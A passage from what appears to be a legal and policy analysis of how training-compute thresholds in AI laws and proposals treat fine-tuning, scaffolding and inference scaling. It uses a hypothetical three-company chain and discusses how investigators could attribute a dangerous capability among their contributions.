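The difference matters for the capabilities that lawmakers worry about. Someone trying to break into a computer can check each attack a model suggests by seeing whether it works, though failed attempts may alert the owner. A list of 200 suggestions would be much less useful to someone designing a biological weapon, who might need a laboratory experiment to check each one.

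### Success against token budget

The best recent evidence on long agent runs comes from cybersecurity. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. So C's million tokens per task is quite a small budget, and someone with far less money than an AI company could pay for fifty times as much.

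Returns diminish even when each doubling of the token budget brings the same gain. Starting from 1 million tokens, that gain takes 1 million more, while starting from 32 million it takes another 32 million.

The token budget also affects how long a task a model can complete. AISI measures a hacking task's length by the time a skilled human would need, and estimates the longest task a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, this estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One of its simulated attacks on a company network, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

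Outside hacking, the benefit varies. McFadyen and colleagues took leading models from 2025 and early 2026 and raised their budgets beyond the highest that evaluators commonly use:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tried (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
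| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure is uncertain because there were only 12 problems and the models differed widely. The two programming tests show little gain partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. AISI puts the gain on programming tests at about 25% when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a clearer case of extra tokens not helping, because its usual budget is tiny and a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference.

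McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, partly because they solve harder tasks that older models rarely solve. On the mathematics test, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the later ones. This suggests that paying for more tokens may not turn an old or weak model into a strong one.

### Can inference replace training?

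In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for comparing these gains with those from training. If an enhancement improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, its compute-equivalent gain is 10.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, used a similar comparison in 2025 to argue that laws based on training compute may be in trouble. His argument first appeared in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which gives a rule of thumb:

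effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose somebody trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Those four extra orders of magnitude of inference are worth about 2.8 orders of magnitude of training, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. A law that applies above 10^25 or 10^26 training FLOP would cover the larger model but not the smaller one.

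Few people could afford 10,000 times the usual inference on everything they do with a model. But someone who cares about only a few tasks could, and Ord suggests that such a person might go as high as 100,000 times. Caparelli Piochi says that an agent's total inference can far exceed the computation used to train its model. That may well be true of a popular service, but C would have to run about 6 million tasks to match A's computation, since training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running a model. A criminal who needs one task done can multiply his inference many times over and still use a tiny fraction of A's computation.

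Ord's main reservation is that models reach plateaus, where more inference stops helping until somebody invents a better way to use it. He gave this more weight in October than he had eight months earlier, when he wrote of "breaking" the training-threshold approach. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) concluded that inference "complicates" training thresholds but is no reason to abandon them.

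Fernando Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the argument on public benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He did this work during a fellowship with MIRI, whose draft treaty relies on training thresholds. He sorted models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every period he examined. Models with more training compute also did better at any given token budget.

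He estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, a factor of about 25. His own numbers give a somewhat smaller increase. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

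The slip makes inference look like a worse substitute for training than his data suggest, but correcting it neither confirms nor refutes Ord's example. At 14.4 times the inference for each tenfold saving in training, a thousandfold saving would require about 3,000 times the inference. At 25 times, it would require about 16,000. Ord's 10,000 lies between them. Ruiloba Portilla mainly disputes whether anyone can make the trade three times in a row, because his curves flatten out, though his GPQA comparison covers only one tenfold saving.

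The trade also depends on the task. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are useful to compare because they were released together and the larger had about nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller from the same proportional increase in tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but that the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test. The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder tests, and tasks that require dangerous capabilities are presumably hard.

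This evidence has weaknesses. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, so most of the figures for closed models are estimates. Models trained with more compute may also have had better data or better fine-tuning, so compute may not explain all of the difference in performance. Ruiloba Portilla also did not study repeated sampling with a checker, which is how someone might get the most out of a small model.

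His plateaus also come from tests where the model mostly reasons by itself before answering. In hacking tasks, the model can try something and see what happens. In tests on simulated networks, AISI found no plateau between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to get the benefit. I think the two results are compatible, since extra tokens are more useful when the model keeps receiving new information.

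The cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI ability is also falling, by a factor of 73 a year on Ruiloba Portilla's estimate. Other ways of averaging his data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Much of the fall comes from newer models that reach the same score with less computation. C would get the full benefit only by replacing A's model with a newer one, and A would then have a good defence.

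### Training the next model on the output

Ord also argues that inference can produce training data. A developer gives a model far more inference than usual so that it produces better answers than it normally could. The developer then trains a new model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

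DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo Zero, began with random weights and used them to guide a search through possible moves. The search played better than the model alone, so DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves the search would choose, then ran a new search with the improved model. After 36 hours the system was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. The final model had a rating of 3,055 without search, so computation during play added 2,130 points.

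Go has a perfect checker, because the rules determine who won. Ord is unsure whether the method would work for language models, and in October 2025 he had seen no company succeed with it. DeepSeek came close when it trained R1 on an earlier version's solutions, but R1 still has to write long reasoning. In the method as Ord describes it, the new model would no longer need the extra inference.

Ruiloba Portilla considers this the more serious threat to training thresholds, although his evidence is indirect and doesn't show that anyone is running the full loop. Companies increasingly train small models on more text than would be best for a given training budget, because small models are cheaper to run. This and falling prices make it cheaper to generate large amounts of reasoning for training.

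If C fine-tuned B's model on the best answers from C's own system, some of the capability that now depends on the scaffold would move into the weights. C would then be a modifier, and anyone who received the new weights could use that capability without C's software.

### How far a modest model can be lifted

Frieder's system is probably the most striking recent example with an open-weight model. It used a Qwen model with 176 billion parameters and ran on one graphics card for nine hours without internet access. Its agents tested ideas about each game's rules and recorded what they had confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, while ARC Prize lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, at 5.81%. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the models and the sets of games were different. The scaffold explains much of Frieder's result but not all of it, since Frieder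 also removed parts of the model, used distillation to limit the damage, and loaded weights from additional reinforcement learning in one submission.

Better weights still improved results far more than extra inference did in AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8, nearly six times as many. Raising the budget tenfold, to 100 million tokens, improved results by at most 59%. Using the same simulation, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within the budget they allowed, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for the model.

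On tasks where answers can be checked easily and reliably, a modest model can probably match one trained with about ten times as much compute, and a skilled scaffold designer may do considerably better. Ord's thousandfold gain is possible in principle, but the data don't cover gains that large. Where nobody can check the answers, the gain may be close to zero. The gain also stops where the model has no real chance of completing a necessary step, however many times it tries.

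It's hard to know in advance where that point is. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, and it scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's standard scaffold. By the end of the month, OpenAI had raised the score to 38.3% by changing two settings, and Zeng and colleagues had reached 95.35% with a new scaffold.

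## What a training-compute definition counts and what it leaves out

Nothing that OpenAI or Zeng and colleagues did to GPT-5.6 Sol that July involved training, so its status would not have changed that month under a law that defines forbidden models by training compute. Fine-tuning does add to a model's training compute, but often too little to change the total much.

### The arithmetic for A, B and C

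To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, so running it takes about two operations per weight. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change. If P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × P for each token

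The first formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) as an estimate for "dense" language models, which use every weight for every token. The scenario then works out as follows:

| Activity | Calculation | FLOP | Share of A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trains the base model | 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 100% |
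| B fine-tunes it | 6 × 70 billion × 5 billion | 2.1 × 10^21 | 0.25% |
| C runs one task | 2 × 70 billion × 1 million | 1.4 × 10^17 | 0.00002% |
| C runs 100,000 tasks | 100,000 × 1.4 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.7% |

The three companies together use about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The strictest proposal discussed here would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so they would stay below the limit even if a court added up all their compute. C would have to run about 1.1 million tasks to bring the total above the limit, and none of these rules would count C's share.

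The inference formula understates C's compute because it leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. If C's model kept all million tokens in context at once, each task might take several times as much compute, but that would still be negligible next to A's training run.

MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. At that rate, A spent about $840,000 on computation and B about $2,100.

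### The European Union's accounting

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A's model was trained with about a twelfth of that compute. That is still more than 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally regards a model that writes text as "general-purpose", so A has some lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data.

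The European Commission counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text that a model has written) towards the 10^25 threshold, along with pre-training. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100, unless the data is public. Developers that start from existing weights must include the computation that produced them. Developers can leave out testing, failed experiments and the training of any teacher model used for distillation.

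Whether B takes on a developer's duties depends on a different test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a modifier becomes the "provider" of the modified model only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute. One-third of A's total is 2.8 × 10^23, so B would have to train on 667 billion tokens instead of 5 billion to reach that threshold. If B couldn't find out or estimate A's figure, the threshold would fall to one-third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, which is still 16 times what B used.

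For models without systemic risk, the guidelines' one-third test also uses a narrower count, which includes only computation that contributes directly to changing the weights. If B had paid for another model to write its 5 billion tokens, the computation used to write them would probably not count. It isn't clear whether the rule covers writing and grading attempts in reinforcement learning, which took more than half of Xiaomi's budget for that stage.

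It also matters who does the fine-tuning. If A had done B's fine-tuning itself, the extra computation would have counted toward A's total, because the European Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after pre-training as work on the same model. For fine-tuning services, the Commission considers control over the weights an important factor in deciding who modified the model.

The one-third threshold is only an "indicative criterion". The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could in principle treat B's fine-tuning as significant because it was effective, even though it used little compute. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold.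 But the FAQ presents one-third as the working rule, and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach it. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a separate FAQ from the Commission's AI Office links a modifier's duties to the level of modification and to operational control over the resulting system. Operational control could matter to a company like C.

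Sources conflict on whether the Commission revised these guidelines in 2026. The publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them 18 July 2025, and in May 2026 it showed no newer version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives two different dates in 2026 but describes the same 10^23 criterion, so it probably describes the old guidelines. The firm's account of the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, mentions no change to the compute thresholds.

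The penalties are fines, so nobody goes to prison for training a model above 10^25 FLOP or for failing to report it. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### American laws and bills

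California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes civil penalties for violations. The count expressly includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that a developer applies to an earlier model, so a company can't avoid the law by training a model just below the threshold and then continuing the training under another name. The law is less clear about an outsider who downloads a model above the threshold and fine-tunes it slightly. On one reading, all the original compute counts toward his total, and he becomes a frontier developer after spending a few thousand dollars. The definition doesn't mention distillation.

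The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, did address distillation. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and models distilled from them if the distillation used more than $5 million of computation. B's $2,100 is far below that threshold. The June text also relied on civil penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law, so the June text is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to what New York now requires.

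The federal bill S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), also uses a threshold of 10^26. It defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for use in commerce. That would cover modifiers directly, however much computation they used. But the modified system must itself be covered, and A's model is too small by a factor of more than 100, so B would fall outside the definition. The bill doesn't define "substantially".

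S. 2938 would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over their weights, code or data on request. They could not deploy a covered system unless they complied, but the bill would ban nothing outright. The penalty clause provides for daily fines but no prison term, and it doesn't mention the defendant's state of mind. The bill would also require a plan for permanent oversight that accounts for more efficient algorithms, so its drafters evidently expected that the 10^26 threshold would eventually need to change.

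Of the American proposals, only Sanders and Casar's bill combines a training-compute threshold with prison sentences. Its temporary pause applies from 10^25 operations, about twelve times A's total, so A, B and C could be guilty only under the bill's separate ban on superintelligence.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty behind MIRI's thresholds. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would separately ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including on models that existed before the treaty. People could keep using those older models, however large.

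A's training run would be lawful if the authorities had approved it. B's fine-tuning is small enough to need no approval. C only runs a model, and the treaty's inspectors would first check whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one. The whole chain from A to C could therefore comply with the strictest compute limits anyone has seriously proposed.

The treaty would restrict research into better algorithms as well as compute, and MIRI expects inspectors to allow only training methods that existed before the agreement. Without such restrictions, the compute limit would weaken quickly. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and thinks the recent pace is faster. At threefold, a run of 10^24 two years from now would match one of 9 × 10^24 today, which is more compute than DeepSeek-R1 or the larger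 gpt-oss model used. A country that copied the 10^24 limit into its criminal code without the research controls would have a much weaker law than MIRI designed.

| Rule | Status | Main compute line | Position of a modifier | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | Becomes a provider above one-third of the original compute | Fines |
| California SB 53 | Enacted 2025 | 10^26 | Fine-tuning counts towards the total | Civil penalties |
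| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Signed with changes agreed | 10^26 and $100 million | Covers distillation that costs over $5 million | Civil penalties |
| S. 2938 | Bill | 10^26 | Covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system | Fine of at least $1 million a day |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Private proposal | 10^24 | May not post-train above 10^23 | Would depend on each country's own law |
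| Sanders and Casar's bill | Bill | 10^25 for the temporary pause | Depends on verbs such as "develop" and "possess" | Up to 20 years in prison |

### Where the extra capability escapes

Most of these rules count fine-tuning somewhere, which makes it more visible than the other enhancements. But a small amount of computation can make a large difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that enhancements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A's model would then perform like one trained with between 4 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper figure is past the EU's threshold, yet B's contribution to the official count would still be 0.25%.

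Distillation makes the mismatch worse. Xiaomi fine-tuned Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter model on 77.4 billion tokens of output from a teacher model, MiMo. A single pass would have taken about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the level at which MIRI's treaty would start monitoring, yet the fine-tuning multiplied the model's score on Xiaomi's test of software vulnerabilities. Most of the computation behind the new skill went into the teacher, and the European Commission doesn't count the teacher's training. There is a practical reason to limit how much of other models' computation a developer must count, since the web is full of AI-written text, as DeepSeek found, and developers can't trace the history of every page. But the same exclusion benefits a company that deliberately buys a teacher's answers.

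*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a more deliberate version, in which a developer trains a huge model, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller one that falls below the threshold. EU law might cover the unreleased model, because the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells. It's uncertain whether teaching another model qualifies.

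When several companies modify a model in turn, responsibility for it can be unclear even if they all count compute honestly. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is now 1.05 × 10^25, enough for the EU to presume systemic risk. But the first company's own model never reached that threshold, and the second company used only 31% of the original compute, less than the one-third at which it would be presumed to be a provider. Unless the Commission steps in, nobody clearly has the duties that go with the finished model. The gap grows with the number of modifiers, since a hundred companies could each add as much as the second company did without any of them reaching one-third.

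A scaffold adds nothing to a model's training compute, because writing software isn't training. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closest to being an exception. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that its definition of a "covered model derivative" included a copy of a covered model that someone had "combined with other software". But the original model still had to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so C's scaffold around B's version of a modest model would not have counted.

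A training-compute definition also leaves out run-time computation, with one exception. The EU counts only computation that enhances the model "prior to deployment", so it excludes the million tokens C uses on each task. But if C trained a new model on its system's output, the European Commission would count the inference that produced the data, including the answers C threw away. C's 100,000 tasks would add 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP to the new model's total. The EU's count therefore covers, at least on paper, the loop of inference and retraining that worries Ord and Ruiloba Portilla, but not a user running the model for longer.

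### Counting fine-tuning above 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They had in mind an American executive order that President Trump has since revoked, but a criminal statute could use the same rule.

The 15% comes from research on how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. On the formula they use, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measurements of the error vary by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a 2% improvement before they accept that it is real:

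0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

Compute must therefore rise by 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. They argue that a smaller increase is hard to distinguish from the everyday fine-tuning that a regulator can't realistically track. At the end of 2024, one popular website hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

The calculation is sound for a model's general skill at predicting text. B's extra 0.25% would reduce prediction error by about 0.04%, far too little to detect. But capability X is a specific ability, and B chose its training data to produce it. DeepSeek's work on R1 took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3 and raised the model's mathematical ability from mediocre to excellent. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge such exceptions, which would matter most for a criminal law. One is a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of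 the original compute.

Adding fine-tuning compute to the total also has a limited effect. A developer who adds exactly 15% crosses 10^26 only if the base model already took about 8.7 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the rule would cover models of 1.5 × 10^25, but such a model would reach 10^26 only if someone used more than five times its original compute to fine-tune it.

Counting several rounds together is better because it deals with chains. Sixty companies that each did as much as B would add 15% between them. But this creates a new problem for criminal law. The sixtieth company would push the total over the threshold, yet it might not know about the other fifty-nine and would have done no more than any of them.

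### A separate limit on post-training

Under a fixed limit on post-training, like MIRI's 10^23, the modifier only has to measure his own computation and doesn't need to know how much the original trainer used. B used about one forty-eighth of the limit.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero makes a harder test. Its reinforcement learning, which multiplied the base model's AIME score, took 101,000 chip-hours. The European Commission gives a second formula for estimating compute from hardware:

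training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Each of DeepSeek's chips can do about 10^15 operations a second at peak. If the run achieved 5 to 20% of that, the range Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, it used between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's limit would have permitted the run. The treaty would presumably have required approval, since the run exceeded 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors would at least have known about it.

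Lowering the limit enough to catch B would also affect many innocent people. Under a limit of 10^21 FLOP, a company could fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on only about 2.4 billion tokens. A fixed limit also favours small models, because they use less compute per token. Under MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP, a modifier could train a 7-billion-parameter model on ten times as many tokens as a 70-billion-parameter one. The Commission chose a ratio instead of a fixed number partly to avoid this difference. Under either method, a large harmless modification can exceed the limit while a small dangerous one stays below it.

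### Converting other gains into training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust the thresholds when a developer uses a shortcut. For distilled models, they suggest dividing the threshold by ten, which would lower the EU's to 10^24 FLOP. Alternatively, the law could cover every student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold. The second rule would cover B if B had distilled from such a teacher, regardless of B's own training compute. But B would need to know the teacher's training compute, and companies rarely publish it.

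The tenfold figure is also rough. It rests partly on the observation that student models can be ten times smaller than their teacher models, and the savings cited for individual models range from 60% to fiftyfold. A regulator could accept such a rough figure for a reporting rule, but it is a weak basis for a prison sentence.

They propose a similar conversion for inference. They estimate that using two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute than normal usually saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute, so they would add the saving to the model's count. The result depends heavily on what counts as normal. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they put it at about 10^11 operations per request, roughly enough for a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would then use a thousand times the normal amount, and A's model would count as 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP whenever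 it wrote a few paragraphs.

A 1,000-token answer would be a more sensible baseline. C's million-token tasks would then use a thousand times the baseline, and C would cross the EU's threshold while most of A's other users would not. That is closer to the right result, and it would give C some legal responsibility. However, the amount of training compute that a given amount of inference compute can replace varies too much from task to task for C to predict reliably whether a run would break the law.

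California's legislature considered a more general conversion in an early draft of SB 1047. The draft would have covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This test would have accounted for improvements in algorithms, but it would also have required measuring capability, a difficulty that had made compute an attractive measure. The final version dropped the test.

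### Adding a review of consequences

Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test for "substantial" modification that combines a compute threshold with consequence scanning, a review of whether the change introduces a new risk or increases an existing one. They designed the test for the AI Act and for product liability, where a company that substantially modifies a model would become its legal manufacturer.

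A drafter who borrowed this idea would have to decide whether a modification must both exceed the compute threshold and create a serious risk, or whether either is enough. If both were required, B would still escape liability because the fine-tuning used too little compute. If either were enough, B could be liable for fine-tuning that a competent review would have recognised as dangerous. Only the second option would cover small modifications that create a serious risk, and it would make compute almost irrelevant to B's case.

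Hacker and Holweg also recommend testing the base and modified models together and keeping a database of models and their modifications. The database would help the sixtieth company find out about the other fifty-nine. Joint testing could show what B's fine-tuning changed, though B couldn't test a scaffold that C hadn't yet written.

A review of consequences is difficult to use as the definition of a crime, because two careful reviewers may disagree. It would work better as a duty. A statute could require modifiers to carry out a review and keep a record of it, and punish those who skip it or lie about the result. A prosecutor could then prove the offence without showing that the model ever had X.

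### Why lawmakers keep counting compute

Despite these gaps, a developer can know how much compute a model will use before training starts, which matters especially in criminal law. According to the AI Act's preamble, training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". The European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total before the main run and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A prosecutor could use the same planning documents to prove that a defendant knew how much compute the training would use. It would be much harder to prove that he knew his model would have capability X. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 ×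 10^22 FLOP.

The warning is less precise than the round number makes it seem. Training compute has no agreed standard of measurement, and the usual estimates cover only the final pre-training run. If a statute specifies only "trained using more than 10^24 operations", a modifier could argue that fine-tuning doesn't count, and courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so A's reported 8.4 × 10^23 could be as much as 1.09 × 10^24, which is above MIRI's limit. A careful developer would therefore stay well below the limit, and the statute should specify how to count training compute.

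Regulators may not have the resources to check a developer's compute figure independently. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a November open letter in which several campaign groups complained that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only as an initial filter to identify models worth examining. They think evaluations should then determine what precautions the developer has to take. This limited role also explains why they would leave fine-tuning out of the count. In 2024, fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and counting it would require regulators to measure again after every modification. If regulators use the threshold only to choose which models to examine, missing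 B's 0.25% is tolerable as long as somebody eventually tests the finished system.

A ban with prison sentences relies much more heavily on the compute threshold. It would punish a developer whose large model is harmless and ignore B and C, whose small additions are dangerous. Criminal law sometimes accepts punishing harmless conduct. A driver who breaks the speed limit on an empty road is guilty even though he endangered nobody, and people accept this partly because they can read the sign and the speedometer. Ignoring B and C is a more serious problem for a statute meant to prevent a particular capability.

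Compute seems better suited to a narrower crime, such as starting a training run above 10^25 FLOP without notifying the authorities. The developer would know in advance whether the duty applied, and his guilt wouldn't depend on what the model could do or on what strangers later did with it. Such an offence wouldn't cover B and C, because neither trains at anything like that scale. To convict them for X, a prosecutor would have to show what each contributed to it.

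## Finding which contribution caused the capability

If C's system still exists, investigators can take it apart and test the pieces. The system adds B's fine-tuning (F), C's scaffold (S) and C's long inference (I) to A's base model. Each can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations.

### Eight tests

The investigators remove the fine-tuning by loading A's original weights, and the scaffold by giving the model each task as plain text, without tools. They remove the long inference by cutting the allowance from a million tokens to a few thousand. They give every combination the same tasks and mark the answers the same way.

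Suppose the imaginary statute says that a system has X if it succeeds on at least 50% of the tasks. These results are also invented:

| Combination | Success rate | Has X? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 5% | No |
| F | 20% | No |
| S | 12% | No |
| I | 10% | No |
| F + S | 40% | No |
| F + I | 35% | No |
| S + I | 25% | No |
| F + S + I | 70% | Yes |

Only the complete system passes. The score falls to 25% without the fine-tuning, 35% without the scaffold and 40% without the long inference, so all three additions were necessary.

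The additions also make each other more useful. Separately, they raise the score by 15, 7 and 5 points, a total of 27, but together they raise it by 65. The other 38 points come only from combinations. This is quite plausible, since tools don't help a model much if it can't use them properly, and a large token allowance doesn't help a model that stops early.

The investigators need to test the model on enough tasks to be sure of these numbers. With only 100 tasks, chance could easily shift a score of 40% by 10 points in either direction, so the true rate for F + S might be close to 50%, and a jury could reasonably doubt whether the long inference was necessary. With 1,000 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 3 points.

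### Dividing up the gain

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide a joint gain among the people or things that produced it. Investigators consider every order in which fine-tuning, scaffolding and inference-time compute could be added, and note how much each one raises the score when added. The Shapley value of each is its average increase across all the orders.

| Order | Points from F | Points from S | Points from I |
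|---|---|---|---|
| F, S, I | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| F, I, S | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| S, F, I | 28 | 7 | 30 |
| S, I, F | 45 | 7 | 13 |
| I, F, S | 25 | 35 | 5 |
| I, S, F | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 28.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 |

In the third row, for example, the scaffold comes first and raises the score from 5 to 12. Fine-tuning then raises it to 40, and long inference raises it to 70. On average, fine-tuning accounts for 44% of the gain, the scaffold for 31% and long inference for 25%. C supplied the scaffold and the inference, so C's share is 56%, larger than B's.

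These shares depend heavily on how the investigators calculate them. The calculation starts from A's model, so A gets no share of the gain. If A counts as a fourth contributor, without whom the success rate would be zero, A gets 30.6 of the full 70 points and B gets only 16.9. If the investigators instead count only whether a system passes, which is the statute's test, F, S and I each get exactly a third, because whichever is added last turns a fail into a pass.

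None of this settles who is guilty. A jury has to decide whether a particular defendant's contribution caused the result at all, and it can't divide guilt by percentage the way a civil court can order a defendant to pay 44% of the damages. If two people each play a necessary part in a killing, both may be guilty of the whole crime. The judge can reflect their different roles in the sentences, and Shapley shares might be useful at that stage.

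### Would the system have had X anyway?

A drug case shaped much of American federal law on this question. Joshua Banka died after a binge that included heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. A federal statute imposes at least 20 years in prison if death "results from" an illegally supplied drug. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough.

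In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court rejected that interpretation and reversed the conviction on that charge. The Court reasoned that, in ordinary English, one thing results from another only if it would not have happened otherwise. Lawyers call this but-for causation. A but-for cause doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one. Poison is a but-for cause of death if it kills a man who was weakened by several diseases but would otherwise have survived. A first-inning home run is a but-for cause of winning a baseball game 1–0, but not of winning one 5–2.

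Under the 50% limit, F, S and I are all but-for causes, and so is A's base model. B can't escape by showing that C contributed more. However, a different limit would produce different causes, even though the technology and the scores are the same:

| Legal limit | Without F (25%) | Without S (35%) | Without I (40%) | But-for causes among the additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fails | Fails | Fails | All three |
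| 30% | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fine-tuning only |
| 15% | Passes | Passes | Passes | None |

If the limit is 15%, B's version passes it without C's help, and A's original model would pass it with C's scaffold and inference but without B's help. A strict but-for test would find that neither B nor C caused the result. A similar problem arises in criminal law when two attackers independently give a man fatal wounds at the same moment, and courts generally convict both. The US Supreme Court didn't have to approve or reject that exception, because no expert thought that heroin alone would have killed Banka. It noted that five states had enacted special rules for concurrent causes. It also described a rule, proposed in a textbook on civil liability, that would treat each person as a cause if their combined conduct made the difference and the usual test would absolve them all. According to the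 textbook, no court had adopted that rule by 1984.

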